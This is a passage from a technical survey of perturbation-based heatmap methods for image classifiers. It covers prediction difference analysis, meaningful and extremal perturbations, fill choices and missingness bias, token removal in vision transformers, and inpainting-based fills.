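Better fills do not help when several parts of an image are each enough on their own to produce the classifier's answer. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, call this saturation. Their simplest example is a classifier that outputs the largest of three numbers, each either 0 or 1. The output for the input (1, 1, 0) is 1, and deleting any one of the numbers leaves it at 1, so all three score zero.

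They also removed parts of a photograph of two zebras. Removing one zebra's head lowered VGG's probability for "zebra" only from 0.9999 to 0.9995 and left AlexNet's unchanged to four decimal places. Part of the problem is that they used raw probabilities. In log odds, VGG's fall is about 2.3 bits, before the correction for extreme probabilities. However, they found that even the scores before the softmax did not always show an effect.

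Their contextual version instead keeps one patch, discards the rest of the image, enlarges the patch to the network's full input size and runs the classifier on it. If the patch alone gives a lower probability than the whole image, the method divides the difference equally among all the other patches. For (1, 1, 0), the first and second numbers each give the full output alone, so there is no difference to divide. The third gives 0 alone, so the method divides the difference of 1 between the other two, which get 0.5 each.

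This arithmetic ranks patches by how strongly each one supports the class by itself, so the contextual map shows which patches are sufficient, while the original map shows which are necessary. The contextual version also needs no fill, but a 20-pixel patch enlarged to 224 pixels is itself an unusual image. Gu and Tresp warn that the method works best with classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and position, and does not suit networks trained on centred digits.

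To compare the maps, the researchers covered the highest-scored point in each of 1,000 images with a small patch of average colour. VGG's output fell more when contextual maps chose the point than when the original maps or LIME's did. This result supports the location of the contextual maps' peak but tests little of the rest of the map. The contextual version took 43 seconds per image on VGG, compared with 87 minutes for the original, partly because its window moved five pixels at a time instead of one.

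PredDiff, the version by Blücher and colleagues, keeps the original deletion step but can apply it to irregular image segments instead of squares. It also estimates the uncertainty of each score by resampling the fills. To reduce saturation, they first calibrate the classifier by dividing its pre-softmax scores by a single number, so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. If the network is less certain at the start, its output can change more after a deletion. Calibration cannot help in the example with three numbers, where the output does not change at all.

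For such cases they measure a joint effect, the drop from deleting two parts together minus the drops from deleting each alone. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two features is 1, and all four combinations are equally common. When both features are 1, deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the expected output from 1 to 3/4, so the joint effect is 1/4.

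In photographs of birds, Blücher and colleagues found the largest joint effects among segments that already had high individual scores. In each of five photographs, they looked for partners of the three highest-scored segments and compared these with three segments chosen at random. Such a search could easily miss two segments that each score zero because either one is enough for the prediction, and a single-deletion map leaves out the same segments.

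## How does meaningful perturbation make a heatmap?

Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbation searches for the smallest deletion that stops the classifier from recognising the object, and the mask that describes this deletion becomes the heatmap. Unlike occlusion and the original prediction difference analysis, the method can delete several regions at once. In an example from Fong (2020), *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, a network classifies a photograph as "flute" with a probability of 0.9973. Blurring the region that the search selected lowers the probability to 0.0007.

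### The basic objective

The mask $m$ has a value for every pixel. As before, 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it, but the mask can now also take values in between, which delete the pixel partly. If $\Phi(x;m)$ is the image after the deletion, the search looks for the mask that minimises

$$\lambda \sum_u \big(1-m(u)\big) + f_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big)$$

The sum measures how much of the image the mask deletes, and $f_c$ is the probability of the class. Without the first term, deleting the whole image would usually be a good solution. The term adds $\lambda$ to the objective for each completely deleted pixel, so deleting a pixel completely only helps if it lowers the probability by more than $\lambda$.

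There are far too many masks to try them all, so Fong and Vedaldi use gradient descent. In each step, they run the classifier on the partly deleted image, then work backwards through the network to calculate how a small change to each mask value would change the total. They adjust all the values a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeat this 300 times. One heatmap therefore takes 300 forward and 300 backward passes. Agarwal and Nguyen's occlusion maps took thousands of forward passes, and prediction difference analysis takes hundreds of thousands.

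The search starts with the smallest deleted circle in the middle of the image that achieves 99 per cent of the drop in probability that deleting the whole image would cause. This may help with the car whose two wheels are each enough for the model to predict "car". In the untouched photograph, blurring one wheel slightly does not change the probability, so the gradient at both wheels is zero and the search could not start from that image. If the starting circle covers both wheels, the size penalty shrinks it until uncovering either wheel would restore the "car" prediction.

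Gradient descent stops at a mask that small changes cannot improve, so a smaller mask may exist somewhere else in the image.

Fong and Vedaldi plot $1-m$ so that important regions appear bright. A pixel's brightness shows how strongly the final mask deletes it. Each score in an occlusion map is a measured drop in probability, but meaningful perturbation measures the drop only for the mask as a whole, so a pixel at 0.8 is not necessarily twice as important as one at 0.4.

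### Three fills

Fong and Vedaldi define three deletion operators, with blur as the default.

| Fill | New value of pixel $u$ | Where $m(u)=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu_0$ | An average colour, $\mu_0$ |
| Noise | $m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\eta(u)$ | A random value, $\eta(u)$, drawn separately for each pixel |
| Blur | Weighted average of the pixels around $u$, with a Gaussian of width $\sigma_0(1-m(u))$ | The strongest blur, with $\sigma_0 = 10$ pixels |

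At a mask value of 0.5, which partly deletes a pixel, the constant fill mixes the original pixel and the average colour equally, so fine detail remains visible at half its contrast. The blur fill instead applies a blur of width 5, which removes the finest detail and leaves larger shapes.

The original paper's blur formula has $\sigma_0 m(u)$ where the table has $\sigma_0(1-m(u))$. As printed, it would blur a pixel most where the mask is 1, although the other two formulas keep the pixel there. The table's corrected version agrees with *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019), which uses the same kind of blur. The introduction to Fong's thesis uses the opposite convention, in which 1 means that a pixel is fully blurred.

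### Deletion and preservation

The objective above describes what Fong and Vedaldi call the deletion game. They also define a preservation game, which looks for the smallest region that keeps the probability high when everything else is gone. It minimises

$$\lambda \sum_u m(u) - f_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big)$$

The two games can select different regions. For the car, deletion requires removing both wheels, while preservation can keep just one. The second wheel then looks irrelevant, although the classifier would rely on it if the first were missing.

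Fong and Vedaldi describe the face of a Pekinese dog as a minimally sufficient part, but their mask comes from the deletion game. It shows that the network no longer recognises the dog without its face. The preservation game would test whether the face alone is enough.

Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid, which rewards a high score for the selected region on its own and a low score for the rest of the image. In the two-wheel example, the selected region has to include both wheels, because leaving one out would keep the score of the rest high.

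### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

A mask for an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values. With so many values to adjust, the search can lower the probability without removing the object, by creating a pattern that disrupts the network's prediction. Researchers call such patterns artefacts.

Fong and Vedaldi show two examples, both photographs that GoogLeNet had classified correctly with high confidence. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added elaborate swirls along the rim. They computed this mask with all three fills together, to lower the probabilities of the network's top five classes. In a photograph of a pole against the sky, a mask computed with a constant fill left the pole in place and drew sharp marks in the sky. Both masks would be misleading as heatmaps, since the network had not used any swirls or marks to classify the original photographs.

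Constant and noise fills make artefacts easy to create because they add new colours to the image. A grey stroke across a blue sky adds new edges, just as an occlusion square does. Blur makes artefacts less likely because it only uses colours that are already nearby. A blurred patch of plain blue sky is still plain blue, so no mask can create a pattern there. Artefacts are still possible at the rim of a cup, for example, where a mask can create a pattern by blurring some points and leaving others sharp.

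In the preservation game, a mask's artefacts can imitate the object itself. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, computed such masks for 500 ImageNet photographs and counted the edges in each masked image that were absent from the original. Masks with no smoothness constraint added very many edges. In one case, the mask produced an artificial barn in a photograph of a barn.

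### The full objective

To discourage artefacts, Fong and Vedaldi add a second penalty, shift the image at random and use a coarser mask. The full objective is

$$\lambda_1 \sum_u \big(1-m(u)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[f_c\big(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau);m)\big)\Big]$$

Meaningful perturbation uses a mask of only 28 × 28 cells. It enlarges the mask by a factor of eight to cover the 224-pixel-wide image, then smooths it with a Gaussian of width 5. Each cell controls an area roughly 8 pixels wide, so the mask cannot contain thin lines.

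The middle term is the total-variation penalty. It adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, and with the default $\beta=3$ it cubes each difference first. The default weights are $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ for size and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$ for total variation. If both penalties are sums over the 784 cells, as the formula suggests, their effects are easy to calculate:

| Mask | Size penalty | Total-variation penalty |
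|---|---|---|
| One isolated cell deleted | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Every other cell deleted, like a chessboard | 0.039 | 15.12 |
| The whole image deleted | 0.078 | 0 |

The search will delete an isolated cell only if this lowers the probability by more than four percentage points. The penalty for a chessboard mask always outweighs the drop in probability, which cannot exceed 1. Because the differences are cubed, going from 0 to 1 in four equal steps incurs a sixteenth of the penalty for a single jump, which favours masks with soft edges. The rounded shapes in these heatmaps therefore come partly from the penalty and do not show that the network's evidence has the same shape.

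The last term averages the class probability over small shifts $\tau$ of the image against the mask. The search approximates this average by drawing a new random shift of 0 to 3 pixels at each step. A mask pattern that only works when it lines up exactly with certain pixels loses its effect, but a mask that blurs a face still does so after a shift of 3 pixels.

Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the method produced no clear heatmap for very small objects, which they attribute to the two penalties. The penalties also do not always prevent artefacts. With both at their default weights, the mask for the photograph with the pole still had marks in the sky when the fill was a constant colour.

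To check whether their finished masks depended on artefacts, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed them further and turned them into black-and-white shapes. They then applied these to 5,000 ImageNet images with each of the three fills. The class probability fell quickly with all three, although they had computed the masks using only blur. This is good evidence that the drop did not come from fine patterns in the masks, because the simplification would have removed them. It is weaker evidence that the masks mark the best region, because Fong and Vedaldi did not test other regions of the same size.

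Researchers can also compare masks across many images. Fong and Vedaldi compared the mask values at the eyes and the feet in 3,558 photographs of animals from 76 classes. In every class, the masks deleted the eyes more strongly than the feet on average. The mask value at the feet was 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison.

### Classifiers that can only be queried

The search in meaningful perturbation needs gradients, although Fong and Vedaldi describe the method as suitable for any black box. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) separates methods that assume a differentiable model from black-box methods, which assume nothing about the model. Occlusion and prediction difference analysis need only the classifier's output, so they also work on a commercial model behind a web interface, or on a model with no useful gradients, such as a decision tree.

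One could estimate the gradient by changing each of the 784 cells slightly and rerunning the classifier. That would take 785 runs per step, or 235,500 for 300 steps, which removes the method's speed advantage. The interface would also have to report probabilities precisely enough to show the effect of a tiny change.

Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal avoid searching for a mask for each new image by training a second network to predict it. This makes heatmaps almost instant, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that someone then has to check the second network too.

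### Fixing the area

The full objective adds a probability, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Fong and colleagues object that different weights on these terms produce different masks, with no clear way to compare them. One mask may be larger than another because the network needs more evidence in that image or because the weights suit that image less well.

Their alternative, called extremal perturbations, fixes the area in advance. By default it uses the preservation game, and asks which 5 per cent of the image, for example, gives the highest class score when the rest is blurred:

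$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \sum_u m(u) = aN}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; f_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the chosen fraction of the image, $N$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks. In these experiments, $f_c$ is the score before the softmax.

To enforce the area, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and penalise any difference from a fixed target. For ten pixels and an area of 20 per cent, the target is eight zeros followed by two ones. The penalty also pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, so that each pixel is either kept or deleted. They give the penalty a weight so large that its exact value hardly matters.

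Fong and colleagues also build smoothness into the mask instead of penalising roughness. Ordinary smoothing averages neighbouring values, so a small kept region would fade. They give each pixel the largest value in its neighbourhood after reducing the values of more distant pixels. A pixel with the value 1 then stays at 1, and the mask slopes down gently around it.

They repeat the search for six mask areas between 5 and 80 per cent of the image, with 1,600 steps for each. The smallest area that preserves the network's original score is the extremal one. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15 per cent of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph. To get a heatmap with graded values, they add up masks of different areas and blur the sum, so pixels that appear in the smallest masks get the highest values.

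The search can miss a smaller mask that produces an equally high score, although Fong and colleagues say that no such mask exists. Gradient descent doesn't always find the best mask, and their list of areas has nothing between 20 and 40 per cent.

They also report that for 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the extremal one. They take this to mean that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. The figure is less impressive than it looks because the test only compares areas below the extremal one. If the extremal area is 5 or 10 per cent, the list of areas contains at most one smaller area, so the image passes automatically.

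The smooth masks largely avoid adding edges. Kolek and colleagues found almost no added edges with extremal masks that kept 20 per cent of the image. But smooth masks cannot separate fine details that are close together, such as a harp and the child playing it. Kolek and colleagues instead apply the mask to shearlets, building blocks that represent the edges and textures of an image. Their method isolated the harp, which suggests that the network did not need the child. It takes about five times as long as the smooth masks.

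### Several masks for one image

Fong and colleagues compute the mask for each area from scratch, so the 10 per cent mask need not contain the 5 per cent mask. In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) train a small network that takes a pixel's position and the desired area and returns the mask value. The same network produces the masks for all areas, so they grow more smoothly. Training takes about three minutes per image.

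For some photographs, Byra and Skibbe got plausible masks that did not overlap at all when they started the small network from different random weights. They then searched for more masks by penalising overlap with the earlier ones. For a photograph of a boat, the first masks covered parts of the boat, and later ones also covered sky and water. A single preservation mask therefore shows one region that is enough for the classifier to predict the class, and the starting weights can determine which region it shows.

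*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) restricts the mask much more severely, to a single closed curve around a centre, defined by only 13 numbers in the standard settings. Such a mask cannot form swirls or scattered specks. In the paper's example, nine starting positions all led to the same object. However, the curve cannot follow holes or deep notches, and it fits long, thin objects badly. On 100 ImageNet photographs with a standard ResNet-50, extremal perturbations had the higher faithfulness score, at 0.091 against 0.050 for the contours, but the margins of error overlap widely.

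Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, let the search choose the area as well. Their method, SEAMS, uses the preservation game and gives the mask a limited budget, so that keeping more of one region leaves less for the others. The search can change the budget, but the method penalises larger ones. This brings back a penalty weight, although they use the same weight for every network. The fill combines a blurred copy of the image with a strongly distorted one, which is meant to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring.

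SEAMS takes 2,000 steps and uses four versions of the fill in each. Trędowicz and colleagues tested it by keeping only the top 10 per cent of pixels and filling the rest with values estimated from their surroundings. On a vision transformer, the average probability of the class was 74.2 per cent, compared with 23.7 for extremal perturbations and 42.8 for iGOS++, another mask search. The margin is large, but the test measures almost exactly what SEAMS optimises. A deletion mask could score badly on it and still correctly show which region the network needs.

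Five runs of SEAMS with different random seeds gave similar masks, with a correlation of about 0.84. But each run starts from the same uniform mask and the seed changes only the random distortions, so these runs do not show whether different starting masks would lead to different regions, as they did for Byra and Skibbe. Trędowicz and colleagues also warn that their masks depend on the fill. The selected pixels are enough for the model to predict the class when blurred and distorted copies of the same photograph surround them, but might not be enough on a plain grey background.

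## What does a classifier make of grey, noisy or blurred patches?

A convolutional network processes a grey square as part of the picture, using the same calculations it applies to the photograph around it. Even a patch of zeros produces activity, because the network's layers add constants to their results.

No colour can stand for "nothing" in every image. Take a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, drawn in white on black. A black patch over the left side of an 8 removes two strokes and so turns it into a 3. The same patch over the left side of a 3 leaves the image unchanged, although the empty space there is what distinguishes a 3 from an 8. A white patch would reveal that the space matters, but it would do so by adding something to the image.

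A fill can distort a region's score in three ways. It can leave evidence behind, so that a region the classifier uses scores too low. It can add evidence, usually for another class, so that the score partly measures the fill. It can also push the image out of distribution, and the output may then change even if the deleted content did not matter.

### Six simple fills

| Fill | Evidence it can leave | Evidence it can add | How unlike a training image |
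|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | The object's outline, if the mask follows it | Objects of that colour | Very, unless the colour is a natural background |
| Noise | The outline, as above | Fine texture | Very |
| Blur | Colours and large shapes | Objects that look hazy or smooth | Less than the fills above |
| Shuffled pixels | All the colours in the patch | Speckled texture | Very in detailed areas, hardly at all in plain ones |
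| Patches from training images | Little | Parts of other objects | Natural inside the patch, but not at its border |
| Average of the dataset | Whatever is the same in every image | Little, if the images line up | Little if they line up; otherwise much like a constant colour |

The wrong constant colour can suggest a particular class. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, covered the labelled objects in ImageNet photographs exactly along their outlines. When the fill was black, a ResNet-50 often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse.

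The outline of a mask can also reveal the object, since a black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi swapped the diagonally opposite quarters of each mask, which destroyed the outline but kept the covered area the same. They found that black and grey fills let the network use the outline, especially for sunglasses and obelisks. An occlusion square doesn't reveal the object this way because it has the same shape everywhere, but a mask search can trace the object's outline.

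Filling a patch with noise removes its colours as well as its shapes, but a map based on a single random fill may change from run to run. Shuffling the pixels within a patch keeps all their colours, so the map would not show a classifier's reliance on colour, such as the blue of a sky. Filling the patch with pieces of training images is the marginal sampling that Zintgraf and colleagues criticised. Averaging over many such fills helps only partly, because each altered image still contains a piece of another picture.

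The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) finds no common standard for erasing information from an image and suggests blur as one of two good candidates. How well blur works depends on its strength. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) points out that blurs 3 or 5 pixels wide, which earlier studies used, can leave the class probability far above zero even when they cover the whole image. A width of 10 pixels, the default in meaningful perturbation, brought it close to zero.

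Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) also used a width of 10 in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, but could still roughly recognise the objects in completely blurred photographs. Their blur was weaker because they cut it off 10 pixels from each point, which reduces its effective width to less than 6.

Blur can also add evidence. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) made occlusion maps for networks that control robot arms from camera images, and some of these networks confused the blurred spot with the target. The researchers instead filled each gap with the matching part of an average of many camera frames, which removed the false marks in their examples. This works because the camera and the background stay largely the same, so the average shows the scene as it usually looks. It would not work for holiday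 photographs, which vary so much that their average is close to a plain colour.

### How much the fill changes a heatmap

Brunke and colleagues tested how such choices affect RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. They used a ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs.

Before changing the fill, they checked whether RISE produces the same map each time. For each of 1,000 photographs, they made three maps from independent sets of 32,768 random masks, about four times the 8,000 that RISE normally uses with this network. Only 389 photographs had stable maps, meaning that the distance between the maps stayed below a fixed limit. That number depends heavily on the limit, which they set at the most common distance in their sample and then checked by eye.

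One of the failures clearly arose because the photograph shows several goldfish. With half the picture visible, almost every mask leaves at least one of them in view, so the probability of "goldfish" stays high whatever the mask covers. When the masks left only a tenth of the picture visible, the three maps agreed, but only after nearly all 32,768 masks had been used. Covering smaller pieces separated the individual dogs in two photographs, but made the map more stable for one and less stable for the other.

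The test of fills used only photographs with stable maps and compared black, mid-grey, white, the average training colour and a 10-pixel blur. In one photograph, changing the fill changed how many people the map highlighted. In a photograph of a bird, the map highlighted the left wing with one fill and the feet with another. These are two of four published examples, and the paper gives no figure for the whole sample, so they show that the fill can change what a map highlights but not how often it does. The paper's advice not to use current perturbation methods in practice goes further than this evidence.

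Researchers often call a fill neutral if the class probability is near zero when the fill covers the whole image. The average colour and the blur both passed this test in Brunke and colleagues' examples. But the test does not measure how the network responds to a patch of the fill inside a photograph, and a heatmap depends on that response.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for the distortion that a fill causes. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide, and blacked out increasing numbers of squares. When they blacked out half the squares at random, a ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions already had little to do with the picture when a quarter of it was black, and they changed quickly even when the least conspicuous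 squares were blacked out first.

One can measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class. If $p_c$ is the share of original images that it assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of covered images, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The bias is zero if each class receives the same share of the covered images as of the originals. If a network splits the original images evenly between two classes but assigns 90 per cent of the covered ones to the first, the bias is 0.37 with natural logarithms. The measure misses errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of cats that become dogs and dogs that become cats.

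Jain and colleagues got much the same results as with black when they used the average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it. They also made LIME explanations with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet-50, the most important squares under any two colours matched hardly more often than randomly chosen squares would.

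The pattern of the deleted squares causes much of the damage. Balasubramanian and Feizi covered between none and all of each photograph and averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over the whole range:

| What they covered, in random order | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares of 16 pixels | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Irregular segments that follow the image's contours | 40% | 46% | 55% |

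Scattered black squares look like a crossword. Accuracy with black was 34 per cent when the squares covered the most important areas first, higher than when they were placed at random, because the important areas lie next to each other and don't form a grid. Layer masking, the researchers' own method, discards the results that depend only on the covered area at each layer of the network. It also extends the visible area slightly with averages of neighbouring values to avoid a sharp edge.

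These figures do not carry over directly to the three methods compared here. A 29-pixel occlusion square covers less than 2 per cent of a 224-pixel image and forms no grid. LIME and RISE cover many pieces at once, so they are much more exposed to missingness bias. Jain and colleagues tested a version of meaningful perturbation that used a black fill instead of blur. When the highest-scored squares were blacked out, its masks did no better than random ones. The test also suffers from missingness bias, because blacking out random squares changed the predictions about as quickly, so it gives little information about the masks.

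The bias also occurs in medical images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that black squares shifted a brain-scan classifier's predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. This happened even when they left the central squares uncovered, where the tumour was most likely to be.

Training the network on images with missing squares largely removed the bias in Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50, but the resulting heatmaps explain the retrained network rather than the original. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network as it is and correct its output. For $m$ classes, they multiply the raw scores by an $m \times m$ matrix and add $m$ constants, choosing both so that the predictions for covered images match those for the originals. This reduced the bias and improved LIME's explanations of the brain scans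 on their test. But the correction uses only the scores, so it cannot separate a fall in the "tumour" score caused by the black squares themselves from one caused by a square hiding the tumour.

### Leaving out image tokens

A vision transformer lets researchers delete a region without filling it. It divides the image into patches, usually 16 pixels wide, and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues left out the tokens for the deleted region. The predictions stayed spread across the classes, and when one changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Part of this result comes from the network's design, since even with black squares the transformer had much less bias than the ResNet-50. Leaving out the tokens reduced the bias further.

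*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) leaves out one token at a time, which amounts to occlusion without the grey square. With 196 tokens, a map takes only 197 runs of the model. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) removes tokens one after another to find those that a diagnosis depends on most.

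*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea to vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. It deletes a region by blocking the model's attention to that region's tokens. The method learns to predict the effect of a deletion from attention weights the model already computes, so it doesn't have to repeat the deletion for every region and every passage of text.

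Leaving out tokens suits occlusion better than meaningful perturbation, because meaningful perturbation's gradient search needs mask values between present and absent, and a token can only be one or the other. Leaving out tokens also limits the deleted region to whole patches.

A shortened list of tokens can itself be out of distribution. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) hid random patches and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from those for the full image. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods changed the probabilities little, including replacing patches with zeros or with patches from other images. As more patches went missing, the probabilities moved further, even when they hid the tokens completely. Training on incomplete images largely solved the problem, and hidden tokens and zeros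 then worked about equally well.

Jain and colleagues concluded that transformers don't need such training. But they looked mainly at the top class, which can stay the same while its probability falls a long way. Heatmaps show changes in probability, so the measure Covert and colleagues used is more relevant.

Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) ran a much harsher test in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*. They kept a random selection of about a tenth of the 441 patch tokens, repeated this 1,000 times per image, and scored each token by how much its presence raised the class probability. When they removed the other tokens halfway through the network, the transformer DINOv3 kept its original prediction in 52 per cent of cases, but SigLIP 2 in only 9 per cent. SigLIP 2's heatmaps also spread their weight almost as evenly between object and background as a blank map would.

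The difference comes from "sink" tokens, which gather information about the whole image. DINOv3 has extra sink tokens that belong to no patch, so they remain after the deletion. SigLIP 2 has none and stores the information in a few patch tokens. Sparing the five patch tokens with the largest values raised SigLIP 2's share of unchanged predictions from 9 to 37 per cent and moved the heatmap onto the object, while sparing five random tokens hardly helped. Sparing the largest tokens doesn't work when tokens are missing from the start, as in ordinary occlusion, because the sinks have not formed yet. But occlusion leaves out only one or a few tokens, rather than nine tenths of them.

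Vision-language models can report an object even after its tokens have been removed. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) removed the tokens of labelled objects and asked three models whether the object was in the picture. Qwen2-VL wrongly answered yes for 35 per cent of photographs showing something often found with the object, and for 15 per cent of those that did not. For photographs that had never contained the object, the figures were 14 and 2 per cent.

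Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the incomplete images were out of distribution. The gap could also have revealed the object, because the remaining tokens keep their positions and so preserve its outline. Covert and colleagues found signs of this in a network they had retrained on incomplete images. A third possibility is that photographs of an object contain more of its usual surroundings than other photographs do.

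### Choosing a simple fill

For a vision transformer, leaving out tokens is the best default as long as most of the image remains. For a convolutional network and varied photographs, the average colour is safer than black, and blur disturbs the predictions least. Because blur keeps colours and large shapes, a second map made with the average colour is worthwhile. If a region scores high only on the second map, the network may be using the region's colour or reacting to the fill.

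Another option is to fill each patch with its own average colour, which makes the deleted area look pixelated. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) did this to a whole photograph of a dog and a cat, and the network's raw scores for the two classes then differed by at most 0.01. This result is promising but comes from a single image.

If the images line up, as with a fixed camera or brain scans that software has aligned, the average image is the best simple fill, because it shows what usually appears at each position.

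A black fill suits images with a black background if the question is what the classifier would predict without a certain stroke or structure. It works for the strokes of a digit, but the background will always score zero, even where its emptiness matters. In a brain scan, black is normal outside the head but not inside it, so an average of aligned scans or a blur suits tissue better. In the radar images of floods, dark pixels look like water and brighter ones like land, so no brightness is neutral. It is safer to make one map with a dark fill and one with a bright fill, and rely only on the regions where they agree.

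## Is it better to fill the gap with generated content?

An inpainter is a generative model that takes an image and a mask marking a gap, and returns a complete image with plausible content in the gap. Researchers train it by cutting holes in photographs and adjusting the model until its fills look real and fit their surroundings. In the deletion formula, the fill $r$ becomes $G(x,m)$, the output of the inpainter $G$, so it depends on what the mask leaves visible. For example, if the mask covers part of a hedge, the inpainter fills the gap with more hedge.

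Filling the gap with an inpainter is conditional sampling, as in prediction difference analysis. The normal distribution in that method is conditioned only on a narrow border around a small square, while an inpainter can use the rest of the image and fill large gaps of any shape.

### FIDO

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, combined an inpainter with a search for a mask. Meaningful perturbation's mask doesn't suit an inpainter, because values between 0 and 1 leave pixels half deleted and an inpainter needs a clear gap. Their method, FIDO, instead gives each pixel $u$ a probability $\theta_u$ of staying in the image. Each step draws several masks of zeros and ones from these probabilities, fills the gaps and runs the classifier. The search then adjusts the probabilities to minimise

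$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\theta}\Big[\lambda\sum_u m(u) - s_c\big(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot G(x,m)\big)\Big]$$

where $s_c$ is the log odds of the class. This is the preservation game again, and the final probabilities are the heatmap. (The paper prints the size penalty with $1-m$ instead of $m$, which would favour large regions, contrary to its stated aim.) The search takes 300 steps, or about a minute per image.

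Chang and colleagues preferred the preservation game to the deletion game because deletion produced more artefacts. A fill can lower the probability of one class by resembling any of the other 999, but is much less likely to raise the probability of one particular class by accident.

They also tested the fill and the search separately, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each heatmap, they cropped the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarged it to full size and ran the classifier on it. If the box covers a share $a$ of the image and the class gets probability $p$, the score, called the saliency metric, is $\log\max(a,0.05)-\log p$. Lower is better, so the metric favours a small box in which the classifier still recognises the class.

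| Search | Blur | Inpainter |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful perturbation | 1.097 | 0.535 |
| FIDO | 0.763 | −0.092 |

The inpainter improved the score with both searches, and FIDO's search improved it with both fills. However, the 0.535 is a best case. To use the inpainter with meaningful perturbation, Chang and colleagues had to convert meaningful perturbation's mask to zeros and ones, and they got this score with the best of eight cut-offs. With a cut-off of 0.5, the score was 1.103, about the same as with blur.

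FIDO was worse at locating objects with the inpainter than with five other fills. On all 50,000 validation images, the box around its highlighted area missed the labelled object in 57.0 per cent of cases with the inpainter, compared with 46.7 to 53.1 per cent with the others. Chang and colleagues did not expect a close match, because their maps mark small parts of an object while the labelled boxes are large.

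### Three methods with and without an inpainter

Agarwal and Nguyen tested whether an inpainter also improves existing methods. They used two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and took 2,000 correctly classified images from each collection. They made maps with occlusion and LIME, filling the removed regions with either grey or the output of DeepFill, an inpainter trained on the same collection as the classifier.

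In preliminary experiments, adding the inpainter to the original meaningful perturbation did not make its maps more accurate, so the search was simplified first. The simplified variant, MP2, has no penalties for size or roughness, no random shifts and no fixed number of steps. It starts with nothing deleted, deletes the two mask cells with the strongest gradients at each step, and stops when the class probability falls to chance level (0.001 on ImageNet). Every cell is either kept or deleted, so the inpainter can use the mask directly.

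Before making any heatmaps, Agarwal and Nguyen compared how well four types of fill remove an object. They outlined the birds in 1,000 photographs with segmentation software, filled the outlined areas and ran a classifier on the results.

| Fill | Birds still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainter | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

They conclude that inpainting removes distinctive features more effectively than common fills. This holds for blur and grey, but the classifier recognised fewer birds with noise than with inpainting. The test also can't show whether a fill hid the bird or confused the classifier, and noise may have done both.

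The result for blur is more informative, because if a classifier still predicts the right species, the blurred image must retain some evidence for it. Agarwal and Nguyen also blurred 2,000 photographs completely, using a width of 10 pixels, and the correct class kept an average probability of 0.32. The same nominal width brought the probability close to zero in Brunke and colleagues' examples, so that drop does not hold for photographs in general.

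The next table shows how the heatmaps performed. The localisation error is the share of images in which the box around the highlighted area overlaps too little with the labelled box. The baseline for localisation is a box around the whole image, and the baseline for the deletion scores is a random map.

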